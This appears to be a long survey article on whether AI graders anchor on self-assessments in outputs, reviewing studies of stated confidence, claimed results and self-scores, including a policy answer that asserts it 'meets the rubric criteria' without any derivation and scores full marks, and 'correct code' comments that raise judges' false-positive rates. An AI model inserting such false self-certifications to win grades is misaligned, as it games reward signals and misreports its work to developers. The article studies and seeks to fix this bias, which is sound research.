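# Do AI graders trust what an output says about itself? Anchoring on stated confidence, claimed results and self-scores

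## Self-assessments, graders and what counts as anchoring

AI developers increasingly use one model to grade the work of another. The grades appear in benchmark tables, and during training they determine which behaviour a model learns to repeat. The graded outputs often contain self-assessments, which are statements about their own quality. An answer may include the words "I am certain", a coding agent may report that all tests pass, and an essay may end with a claim that it covers every required point. If a self-assessment shifts the grade more than it deserves to as evidence, the grader is anchoring, an error that psychologists first described in people. Researchers have begun to measure how large this error is in AI graders, and whether models in training learn to exploit it.

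Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, give an example from the training of a small language model on science questions. The task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, the formula in statistical physics for how probable each state of a system is, under a minimum-separation constraint. The published excerpt of the model's answer contains no equation. It describes a derivation as if the reader had just seen one: "The combinatorial count is first presented, followed by the partition function Z". Then come statements that the answer is at least 7,000 words long, that the argument is factual and, at the end, that "The response meets the rubric criteria." A second model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answer at 1.000, which is full marks. Another answer to the same task, from a model that Wang and colleagues had trained differently, wrote out the partition function and the distribution as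 equations. It got 0.648. (The claim about length was almost certainly false as well. In the default settings the grader's input could hold 8,192 tokens, or word fragments, and 7,000 English words need more than that.)

The grader's prompt contained the conversation, including the answer with these sentences in it, followed by a numbered list of criteria and an instruction to return true or false for each criterion with no explanation. The prompt did not separate the work from statements about it. The answer's last sentence also contained a verdict on the question the grader had to decide, in nearly the same words as the question.

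### Policies, graders and rewards

The policy is the model that produces the outputs being graded. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a language model's action is the text it writes in response to a prompt. A grader is any automated system that scores the policy's output. The two common kinds are reward models and LLM judges. A reward model is a network trained on preferences between answers to give any answer a single number. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score an output or give a verdict on it in words. Tool-using judges are LLM judges that can also run code, query databases or inspect files before giving a verdict.

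In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write LLM judging as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the material to evaluate, C is its context (such as the instructions or the earlier conversation), ⊕ joins the two, and P is the language model that produces the evaluation E. The evaluation may be a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers. A self-assessment is part of x, along with the work it describes, and the formula has no separate term for it.

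Many LLM judges work from a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, usually with weights. In Wang and colleagues' version, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of all positive weights. Negative weights penalise specific faults. One of their questions is about how the pH of water depends on temperature. An answer earns 10 points for making clear that pure water has a pH of 7 only at a particular temperature, 9 for mentioning that the ionization of water absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value needs a temperature beside it. If these were the only criteria, an answer that met just the first and third would score 14/23, or 0.61. Suppose that answer also said "The thermodynamics of ionization is fully explained", and the judge marked the 9-point criterion as met because of this. The score would rise to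 1.0 even though the answer never mentions that ionization absorbs heat.

Reinforcement learning uses such scores to train a policy. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (eight, in Wang and colleagues' default settings), the grader scores each one, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. This procedure maximises the expected score, regardless of what the score came from. Reward hacking means raising the score without raising the quality it should measure. If self-praise adds to the score, the update favours it, and in training experiments policies do come to make such claims more often.

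### Three forms of self-assessment

Self-assessments differ in what it would take to check them.

A *stated confidence* is a phrase such as "I am certain" or a figure such as "90% sure". One wrong answer cannot refute a figure of 90%, since a policy that is right nine times in ten when it gives that figure is still wrong one time in ten. Only a large batch of answers can show whether the policy is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A grader usually has a single answer and no record of the policy's others.

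A *claimed result* is a statement, true or false, that something happened, such as that the tests passed or the migration copied every row. A judge with tools can check it by rerunning the tests or opening the database. A judge that only receives text has to rely on the report, which can look exactly the same even if the tests were never run.

A *self-score* or *claim of compliance* is a verdict in the grader's own terms, such as "9/10" or "the response meets the rubric criteria". Wang and colleagues wrote a stricter grading prompt that calls this pattern "unsupported self-certification" and applies the term to text that asserts an answer is complete, correct or long enough "instead of demonstrating them". These claims should be the easiest to check, because the evidence is in the same document. If an answer is supposed to contain a derivation, the judge can look for it. The Boltzmann example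 is striking because the judge needed no tools or outside knowledge to notice that the excerpted text described equations without giving any.

Real outputs mix these forms of self-assessment. In two sentences, a coding agent's closing message may claim a test result, declare the task complete and express confidence in the fix. An experiment that changes the whole message cannot show which of these affected the grade.

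### Anchoring in people

The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the given value and adjust too little.

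Everyone saw the wheel spin, so the number was clearly worthless as evidence and any shift toward it was an error. An employee's rating of their own work is harder to dismiss, because the employee was there when the work was done. *Accountability forces in performance appraisal* (Klimoski and Inks, 1990) reports an early laboratory experiment on whether such ratings sway a supervisor. *Can Gender and Race Dynamics in Performance Appraisals Be Disrupted?* (Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal) summarises the result: participants rated another participant's work higher after seeing a high self-rating, and lower after seeing a low one, than they did with no self-rating.

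In a later experiment, Shore and Tashchian's *Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal* (2002), 261 undergraduates rated a fictitious subordinate whose work on a clerical task was either very good or moderately poor. Self-ratings raised the grades for poor work but not for good work, and they had less influence than objective information about how people normally perform on the task. Their replication, *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), again found leniency toward poor work and no significant effect for good work. It also varied whether raters expected to give the subordinate feedback, and this expectation alone raised the grades for poor work. So some of the human effect comes from reluctance to disappoint someone the rater will have to face, which may have no counterpart in an AI grader. That reluctance cannot be the whole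 effect, since self-ratings also raised grades when raters did not expect to give feedback.

Bohnet and colleagues studied the same question inside a multinational financial firm, with data from 2015 to 2018. Managers there normally see each employee's self-rating before rating the employee on a five-point scale, but in 2016 they did not. The firm had not planned this change, which Bohnet and colleagues attribute to a time crunch and Harvard Kennedy School, in a later summary, to a software glitch. Average self-ratings did not change that year, but managers' ratings fell. This fits anchoring, because employees on average rated themselves higher than their managers did, so managers who anchor on self-ratings should give lower ratings when they can't see them. But 2016 may have differed from the other years in ways that nobody recorded.

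In the same data, self-ratings and managers' ratings correlated at 0.46 in normal years and at 0.41 in the year when managers could not see the self-ratings. Most of the agreement remained, presumably because employee and manager were both judging the same year of work. Managers may also have relied more on the previous year's rating, which correlated with their new ratings at 0.43, compared with the usual 0.38. Someone who had only the 0.46 might have mistaken it for evidence of strong social influence.

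### When a claim is worth something

A change in grade in response to a self-assessment is not necessarily an error. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are right, and "I am certain" appears in 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The counts for 1,000 answers are as follows.

| | Says "I am certain" | Does not say it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Wrong | 160 | 240 | 400 |
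| Total | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |
| Share right | 75% | 33% | 60% |

A grader that knows these frequencies but can't check the answer should treat the claim as evidence. It should raise its estimate that the answer is right from 60% to 75% when the claim is present, and lower it to 33% when the claim is absent.

Suppose a share p of answers are right, and the claim appears in a fraction a of right answers and a fraction b of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer with the claim is right is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). The claim should therefore multiply a grader's odds that the answer is right by a/b. In the example, a/b is 2, so the odds double from 3:2 to 3:1.

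Suppose training then makes the policy write "I am certain" in every answer without improving the answers. All 1,000 answers now contain the claim and 600 of them are right, so the correct figure returns to 60%. A grader that still gives 75% over-credits the answers by 15 percentage points on average. It cannot detect the change from a single output, because the claim is worded exactly as before. The ratio can also fall below 1. If a policy claims an answer is complete mainly when it has left something out, the claim should lower the grade.

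The same rule limits how far a claim should move a judge that has its own evidence. Suppose a judge has run the tests, seen them fail, and puts the chance that the code is still right at 5%. A claim of success with a likelihood ratio of 2 should raise this to about 9.5%. If the judge switches its verdict to "correct", it has moved much further than the claim justifies. Anchoring is the part of the shift that exceeds what the claim is worth as evidence, so we can't measure it from the shift alone.

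### What a test of anchoring needs

A study has to hold the work fixed by giving the grader the same answer twice, with and without the claim. In the table, answers with the claim are right 75% of the time and answers without it 33% of the time. A perfect grader that ignored every self-assessment would accept answers with the claim about 42 percentage points more often, so comparing the two groups would make it look badly anchored. The 0.46 from the financial firm has this problem.

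It also has to *vary the claim* independently of quality, attaching it to right and wrong answers at the same rate. This makes a equal to b, so within the experiment the claim carries no information about whether an answer is right. The grader would face the same situation if training had taught a policy to make the claim every time, so the shift the experiment measures is the excess credit such a policy could get. That shift matters when grades will serve as a training signal, because the policy benefits from it whether or not the grader had a sensible reason for it. It is weaker evidence that the grader is irrational, since nobody tells the grader that the claim is random, and in ordinary use a confident answer may well be right more often.

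Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) used such a design in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They had eight models score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with five texts each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. The models scored each text with no added information, with a note that it was a revision, and with a note that also gave an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was drawn at random between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text. The revision-only condition is a useful control because telling a model that a text has been revised might lower the grade even without a score. As Kapetanovic and colleagues point out, the control is imperfect because the attempt number and the prior score were added together.

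Finally, a study needs *ground truth*, a check of correctness that does not depend on the grader, such as hidden tests or the final state of a database. Without it, a researcher can show that a grade moved, but not whether it moved toward the truth. If a claim raises the average grade, the grader may be accepting more right answers, more wrong ones, or both. With ground truth, the researcher can compare the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts as right, with and without the claim. Kapetanovic and colleagues had no true scores for their 20 texts, so this part of their work measures only dependence on the prior score. They added an experiment on industry classification data with human labels, where they could count the correct verdicts that turned wrong.

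### Claims by third parties

In several of the best-controlled experiments, the claim comes from someone other than the policy. Kapetanovic and colleagues present their random number as an earlier evaluation. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, told tool-using judges that a domain expert had already reviewed an agent's run and reached a verdict. In Gu and colleagues' formula, these claims belong to the context C, while a self-assessment belongs to x, the material being judged. The experiments show that a statement with no bearing on the work can influence a judge, but they are weaker evidence of how much the policy's own statements do.

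One reason is that the note's effect depends on its source. When Brown and colleagues varied who had supposedly written the note, the effect was largest for a domain expert and smallest for an earlier LLM judge. They also found that the note had roughly half as much effect when it was inserted in the middle of the agent's own record of its run, where a self-assessment would appear, as when it was in the judge's instructions.

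The direction of the influence also differs. Prior scores below 4 mostly lower the grade of a decent text, whereas a policy is rewarded for raising its grade. Brown and colleagues found that on four of their five datasets, a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success did.

Human raters also respond differently to self-ratings than to ratings from other people. *Effects Of Peer Ratings On Supervisor Ratings Of Job Performance* (Shore, Tashchian and Forrester, 2015) used a task similar to the one in the self-rating experiments. The 120 students used an answer key to count a subordinate's mistakes on 40 catalogue items. The good worker had made 5 mistakes and the poor one 12. The students then saw ratings by co-workers before giving their own on a nine-point scale. The poor worker received 3.47 when the peer ratings were low and 5.00 when they were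 high, and the good worker received 4.64 and 6.80. Peer ratings thus influenced the students' ratings of both workers, even though the students had just counted the mistakes themselves, whereas self-ratings had influenced raters only when the work was poor.

All of this suggests that third-party experiments overstate how much a policy's own claims influence a grader. But the experiments could also understate it, because a policy in training tries thousands of phrasings against the same grader and keeps those that score well, while an experimenter tests only one.

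## Experiments on stated confidence

Stated confidence is the easiest self-assessment to experiment on, because a researcher can add a number to the end of an answer without changing anything else. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. The paper first appeared in October 2024 and its models are now small and old, but work from 2026 still cites its findings.

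### Random confidence scores

Leng and colleagues used RewardBench, a test set of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better response ("chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). A good reward model gives the chosen response the higher reward. Before each prompt, they added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10. They ended each response with "Confidence:" and a random whole number, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. The table shows how often each response got the higher reward from ArmoRM, a reward model used in reinforcement learning, and from Tulu-2-DPO, a chat model whose word probabilities can also serve as rewards.

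| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected, no scores | 2,737 to 231 | 2,240 to 745 |
| Chosen with low score against rejected with high score | 1,198 to 1,754 | 1,922 to 1,063 |
| Same chosen response, high score against low | 2,884 to 89 | 1,780 to 1,205 |
| Same rejected response, high score against low | 2,598 to 374 | 1,755 to 1,222 |

When the two responses were identical except for the stated confidence score, ArmoRM preferred the high-confidence version 97% of the time for chosen responses and 87% for rejected ones. Tulu-2-DPO also preferred the high-confidence version, but only about 60% of the time.

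These counts show how consistent the preference is, and the comparison with reversed scores gives some idea of its size. Putting a low confidence score on the better response and a high one on the worse response cut ArmoRM's accuracy from 92% to 41%, so in many pairs the score outweighed the difference in quality. The comparison is deliberately misleading, so any grader that gave stated confidence some weight would lose accuracy on it, but one that could tell which response was better shouldn't lose 51 percentage points.

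The instruction about confidence had a large effect. In an appendix, Leng and colleagues tested 15 reward models with and without it. With the instruction, all 15 preferred high scores on the rejected responses, and the median model did so 83% of the time. Without it, the median was 63%, and two models preferred low scores. When the scores were reversed, ten of the 15 models picked the worse response more often than the better one with the instruction. None did without the instruction, and ArmoRM's accuracy fell only to 89%. The instruction probably matters because it defines the number as confidence that the response is "accurate or helpful", so a 2 reads as a warning about the answer, whereas without the definition it is an unexplained line at the end.

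The design also doesn't compare a high score with no score. Graders could prefer 9 over 2 because they reward confidence or because they penalize doubt. The difference matters for training because, if graders only penalize doubt, a policy that can omit its confidence score gains nothing by stating a high one.

### From the reward model to the policy

Leng and colleagues investigated why chat models overstate their confidence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a chat model against a separate reward model, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chat model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Leng and colleagues took one public model trained with each method, plus the version of each from before that training, and asked all four for a confidence score after each answer. On all six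 question sets, the earlier versions' scores were spread over much of the scale, while most of the trained versions' scores were near the top.

The pattern fits the idea that biased rewards cause overconfidence, but the models before and after training differ in many other ways. The DPO model was trained without a reward model, so a biased one can't be the direct cause of its overconfidence.

Their own training runs come closer to a causal test. They trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with ordinary PPO, and again with PPO after adding the confidence instruction to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Both setups used the same unmodified reward model. The policy regularly included confidence scores in the responses being graded only in the second setup, so any harm from a bias toward high scores should appear there.

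They measured the damage with expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that always states 100% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 30 points. Two models, six question sets and two ways of answering (immediately or after written reasoning) give 24 comparisons.

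The paper's text says that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but in the published results the calibration error rose in only 11 of the 24 comparisons with the starting models. The error was higher with the confidence instruction than with ordinary PPO in 15 of 24 comparisons, including nine of the 12 for Llama3-8B. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Llama3-8B answering immediately had an error of 46 points before training, 43 after ordinary PPO and 55 after PPO with the instruction. On GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems, the same model ended with an accuracy of 10.46% and an error of 89.54 points. These add up to exactly 100, as they would if the model stated 10 out of 10 for every answer. Its AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, was exactly 0.5, or chance. The starting model was nearly as overconfident on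 this test. So there is decent evidence that the bias reaches the policy in Llama3-8B, and weaker evidence in Mistral-7B, where the instruction raised the error in only half of the comparisons.

### Two repairs

The first repair retrains the reward model. Leng and colleagues took ordinary preference pairs, made two copies of each response, one with a random high score and one with a random low score, and trained an existing reward model further on this loss:

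L = −log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

R is the reward for a response with the given confidence score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a number between 0 and 1. The first term is small when high confidence raises the reward of a chosen response, and the second is small when high confidence lowers the reward of a rejected one. For example, the second term is 1.31 if a rejected response gets one point more with a high confidence score than with a low one, and 0.31 if it gets one point less. Training therefore pushes the reward model to give rejected responses less reward when their stated confidence is high. The loss never compares a chosen response with a rejected one, so it needs a reward model that can already tell them apart.

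The retrained model preferred high scores on 38% of rejected responses, down from 94%, while its accuracy on responses without scores hardly changed. But its preference for high scores on chosen responses also fell, from 97% to 64%, when the ideal was near 100%. The training reduced the model's general preference for confidence more than it taught the model when confidence was deserved.

The second repair leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. A program removes the confidence score from the answer and gets a reward r₀ for the rest. It also keeps a running average of these rewards over recent batches, and rescales the confidence score to a number s between 0 and 1. The policy then receives

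r = r₀ + w(r₀ − average)(s − 0.5), with w = 2.

Suppose the average is 1.0, a good answer has r₀ = 2.0, a poor one has r₀ = 0, and both state a confidence of 0.9.

- The good answer receives 2.0 + 2 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 2.8.
- The poor answer receives 0 + 2 × (−1.0) × 0.4 = −0.8.

If both had stated 0.1 instead, they would have received 1.2 and 0.8. High confidence therefore raises the good answer's score by 1.6 points and lowers the poor one's by the same amount.

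With w = 2, this formula simplifies to average + 2s(r₀ − average), which is a straight line in s. A policy therefore does best by stating full confidence when its expected reward is above average and none when it is below. There is never an advantage in stating 0.7, as there can be under scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. The formula also treats an above-average score from the reward model as a sign that the answer is right, so a wrong answer with such a score still gains from stated confidence.

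Both repairs lowered calibration error in the training runs. Leng and colleagues highlight the first repair's result when Llama3-8B reasons before answering GSM8K problems. The error fell from 25.5 to 19.1 points, and accuracy rose from 74.3% to 77.0%. The baseline was PPO with the same confidence instruction and the uncorrected reward model. The second repair lowered the error further, to 15.5 points, with an accuracy of 76.4%.

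Against this baseline, the first repair lowered calibration error in all 24 comparisons but raised AUROC in only 16. Its AUROC values ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, so the scores were still poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Much of the improvement came from the policy being less confident across all answers. That helps a reader who relies on the average confidence, but it gives a grader little help in judging any single answer.

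A DPO version of the first repair, which adds the same two terms to the DPO loss, did better on this point, raising AUROC over the original DPO models in all 24 comparisons. For Mistral-7B reasoning through GSM8K, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72, though further DPO training on the same data without the extra terms alone raised it to 0.60.

The repairs slightly reduced the model's general ability. When Leng and colleagues raised w from 0.5 to 2 for Llama3-8B, calibration error on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, fell from 15.5 to 4.6 points. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, also fell, from 14.7 to 13.7.

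### Newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five reward models still had this problem. Four were recent, including one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, and the fifth was from 2023. The researchers compared answers of the form "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A reward model that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

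All five models preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. More seriously, when a right answer competed with a wrong one, hedging the right answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, so the models often penalized the hedging more heavily than the other answer's error.

Fein and colleagues also ran a close variant of the 2024 experiment, using the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers. A well-calibrated reward model should prefer "high" on right answers and "low" on wrong ones. The correlation between preferred confidence and correctness was 0.35 for the best model, 0.07 for the smallest recent model and practically zero for the 2023 model. The best of these graders therefore respond to confidence partly as they should, but the correlation is weak.

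Their repair changes the reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading). They averaged the activations over hedged answers and over plain answers, and took the difference as a direction that represents hedging. Removing this direction reduced all five models' penalty on hedged answers, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The same method was less reliable for the confidence labels. At full strength, it raised the correlation for one model from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered it for the previously best model from 0.35 to 0.13. A half-strength version avoided that loss but produced almost no gain.

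Fein and colleagues tested short answers to questions with known solutions, so their numbers may not carry over to essays or code. Other researchers now treat the bias as established. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites both experiments for the claim that reward models use expressed confidence as a stand-in for quality. *BiasReducer* (2026), which proposes a general correction for reward models, lists assertive language and hedging among the attributes to correct for.

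### Hedges and assertions before LLM judges

An LLM judge might resist such wording better, since its prompt can tell it to assess only correctness. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests this with the EMBER benchmark. Its first part has 2,000 answers to factual questions, each labelled right or wrong by people. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, once with a phrase of certainty, such as "I am confident that", and once with a phrase of doubt, such as "I'm not sure". The phrases were the 20 most common of each kind in the output of language models. Human annotators then corrected wording that sounded unnatural. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and had to say whether that version was correct.

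The table gives the shares of right and wrong answers that each judge accepted. The share of wrong answers accepted is the false-positive rate. GPT-4 originally wrote all 1,000 answers, of which 844 were right and 156 were wrong.

| Judge | Right answers: plain / certain / hedged | Wrong answers: plain / certain / hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% / 90.1% / 47.8% | 53.2% / 38.4% / 12.8% |
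| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% / 94.4% / 91.8% | 32.1% / 26.3% / 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% / 77.9% / 77.4% | 14.7% / 8.9% / 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% / 86.5% / 88.5% | 8.3% / 8.6% / 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% / 91.2% / 73.7% | 17.9% / 16.7% / 11.4% |

Adding a hedge lowered the share of right answers that four of the judges accepted by between 3 and 47 percentage points, and slightly raised it for GPT-4-turbo. The larger Llama model was far less sensitive to hedging than the smaller one, but GPT-4o, one of the strongest models then available, still rejected an extra 19% of right answers when they contained a hedge. Some of the hedges are strong enough to explain part of this. One begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could take as a refusal to answer.

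Phrases of certainty never raised the acceptance of right answers, and they lowered the false-positive rate for four of the five judges. For the fifth, GPT-4-turbo, the rate rose by 0.3 points, which is less than one answer in 156.

The second part of EMBER has 823 pairs, each with one right and one wrong response to an instruction, and gives the judge no reference answer. All five judges did worse when the right response was hedged and the wrong one was plain. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by 30 points and GPT-4o's by 5. Adding phrases of certainty to the right response also lowered accuracy, but only by a third to a half as much. This smaller penalty may reflect style more than confidence. One of the benchmark's examples reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", and a judge might well prefer a better-written response.

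Nine human judges, three for each version of 100 question-and-answer items, showed almost no effect from stated confidence. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for certain ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. The sample is too small to rule out a shift of a few points, but it would have revealed an effect close in size to GPT-4o's.

A last test measured the effect of hedging on a model ranking. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GPT-4o's responses beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses only, its win rate fell to 22.8%. A model trained to admit uncertainty could therefore drop in such a comparison even if its answers were no worse.

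All five judges date from 2023 and 2024, so these figures are not estimates for current judges. Together with the two reward-model studies, they suggest that a policy can gain by dropping expressions of doubt. None of the three studies shows that claiming certainty does better than saying nothing about confidence. The reward-model studies didn't test this, and in EMBER claiming certainty mostly did slightly worse.

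### How much the words are worth

A penalty for hedging would be partly justified if hedged answers were wrong more often. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured how well phrases such as "fairly certain" track correctness. They had seven models answer questions from seven datasets and express their confidence in words. For each model and dataset, they calculated how often the answers with each phrase were right. If a model is right on 80% of the answers it calls "fairly certain" in one dataset, the phrase gets a value of 80% for that model and dataset.

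These values were fairly stable within a single dataset. When Liu and colleagues used the values from one part of a dataset to predict accuracy on another part, the average calibration error was 8 points, compared with 17 for the models' numerical confidence. But when they applied the values from one dataset to a different one, the error for phrases rose to 18 points.

The ranking of the phrases by accuracy also changed between datasets, so "fairly certain" did not reliably mean more than "probably". The average rank correlation between datasets was only 0.21, and 0.37 for the most consistent model. The accuracy behind a phrase mostly followed the difficulty of the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76, so the same phrase went with high accuracy on easy questions and low accuracy on hard ones. The models also rarely had a phrase that reliably marked a wrong answer. Only four of the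 49 combinations of model and dataset had any phrase with at least ten uses and an accuracy below 10%. More accurate models used the phrases more consistently, so stated confidence may be more informative in newer models.

As in the Bayes example, a phrase's likelihood ratio depends on which model wrote it and on the kind of question, so a grader that sees only one answer should give the phrase little weight. GPT-4o had even less reason to reject correct answers for hedging, because it could check them against a reference answer.

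All these experiments express confidence in a phrase or a number. Liu and colleagues asked for short answers, and they point out that confidence in longer text also depends on features such as sentence structure. A ten-page report can convey certainty without phrases like "I am certain" by stating its findings flatly and leaving out the caveats. An experimenter would have to rewrite the report to remove that kind of confidence, and this could easily change the quality of the work, which has to stay the same for the comparison to be valid.

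## Experiments on declared correctness and earlier scores

The experiments on stated confidence did not settle whether a policy gains by praising its work rather than saying nothing about it. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with LLM judges of computer programs. It compared each judge's verdicts with and without a self-assessment, the comment "correct code", on the program's first line.

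### A two-word comment

The 2,000 programs were submissions to beginner-level contests on AtCoder, a programming contest site. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), the researchers chose 200 problems and took one correct and one incorrect submission for each. The incorrect programs ran but gave wrong answers, so a judge had to find a fault in the logic. The researchers deleted all existing comments. Each judge saw the problem and one program, but had no tests or reference solution and could not run the code. It reasoned through the program step by step, then answered "correct" or "incorrect".

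In C++, the comment cut GPT-4o's accuracy on incorrect programs from 58.4% to 49.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 79.3% to 63.5%. Accuracy on correct programs rose from 89.5% to 94.8% for GPT-4o and from 65.2% to 81.8% for Claude. The table shows the share of programs that each judge accepted, averaged over the five languages, so the last column is the false-positive rate.

| Judge | Right programs accepted: no comment / "correct code" | Wrong programs accepted: no comment / "correct code" |
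|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.5% / 92.8% | 40.5% / 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% / 88.0% | 34.8% / 44.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.0% / 82.3% | 20.6% / 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.6% / 79.4% | 20.8% / 43.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.8% / 54.9% | 10.5% / 18.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% / 54.1% | 9.9% / 34.4% |

In all 30 combinations of judge and language, the comment led the judge to accept more right programs and more wrong ones, much as a lower pass mark would. The test had equal numbers of right and wrong programs, so Claude's overall accuracy hardly changed (72.7% without the comment and 72.5% with it), because the extra right programs it accepted made up for the extra wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 60%, since without the comment it rejected four out of five right programs.

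A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy could therefore miss the problem. With the comment, a pass from any of the judges was weaker evidence that a program was correct. Of the programs Claude accepted, 76% were correct without the comment and 69% with it. A policy that added the comment to its wrong programs would get 8 to 25 percentage points more of them accepted, depending on the judge.

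One of the published examples includes the judge's reasoning. The task is to find how many power strips, each with A sockets, it takes to turn one socket into at least B. With A = 5 and B = 3 the answer is one strip, but the program prints 0. Without the comment, the judge found this bug and rejected the program. With the comment, it found the bug again, remarked that "logically it should be 1", and accepted the program anyway. In this case, at least, the comment changed how the judge treated the bug without stopping it from noticing it.

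### Claims of expertise

The same experiment tested comments about the programmer, using ten sentences that credit the code to an expert, such as "A recognized authority wrote this, guaranteeing the correctness of the approach". Averaged over the five languages, these sentences changed each judge's acceptance rate for right and wrong programs by at most about two points.

This control shows that an extra comment line is not enough to cause the effect. The result is puzzling, though, because the longer sentences are claims at least as strong as "correct code". One possible reason is that "correct" was one of the two verdicts the judge had to choose between. Another is that the short comment has no stated author, so it could pass for a label that somebody added after checking the program, whereas the sentences about experts read like advertising. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

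Comments that credited the code to a beginner had more effect. They lowered Claude's acceptance rate for correct programs by 12 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 5, and lowered both judges' acceptance rates for incorrect programs by about 6 points. Many of these comments warn that the code may contain mistakes, so the effect resembles the penalty for hedging.

Edits that made no claim about the code also changed the judges' verdicts. Replacing the variable names with strings of 24 random letters raised acceptance in most cases. When the researchers added eight unused functions to the Python programs, Gemini accepted 53% of the incorrect ones, up from 36.5%. The comment "correct code" had raised that figure only to 48%. The judges were evidently unsure about many of the programs and easily swayed.

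All six judges date from 2024 or early 2025. Moon and colleagues' 2026 version adds two judges specialised in code, but these are older still. The evidence on newer models is less direct. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 judges, including reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. All of them were sensitive to misleading comments and to variable names, but a misleading comment differs from a declaration that the code is correct. By contrast, Faros AI, the software company behind *The effort halo*, found that its code judges favoured certain coding styles, but that adding comments and persuasive language to the code did not raise its scores.

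### An earlier score next to the text

Kapetanovic and colleagues studied the score from a supposed earlier evaluation, a verdict that comes from outside the work. They instructed GPT-5.2 to write 20 competent but not exceptional texts, and replaced any that were uniformly excellent or poor. A text needed 4.0 on a scale of 0 to 5 to pass. All the prior scores were below that because the study imitates a workflow in which only rejected texts come back for another round.

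The experiment used eight judges, 20 texts, three conditions and four settings for the randomness of the judge's output, with 100 calls for each combination. Of these 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. So many calls give a precise average for each judge on each text, but there are only 20 texts, so the researchers calculated uncertainty intervals by resampling the texts rather than the calls. The table compares the condition with a prior score to the condition with no added information.

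| Judge | Mean change in score | Change in share of texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

The 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, though only just for Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's interval is wide, from −1.14 to −0.25, because the effect varied widely between texts. Some of the decline could have come from texts that started near 5 and had little room to rise. But scores also fell in 50 of the 60 cases where a judge's normal average for a text was between 3.0 and 4.5, by 0.23 on average.

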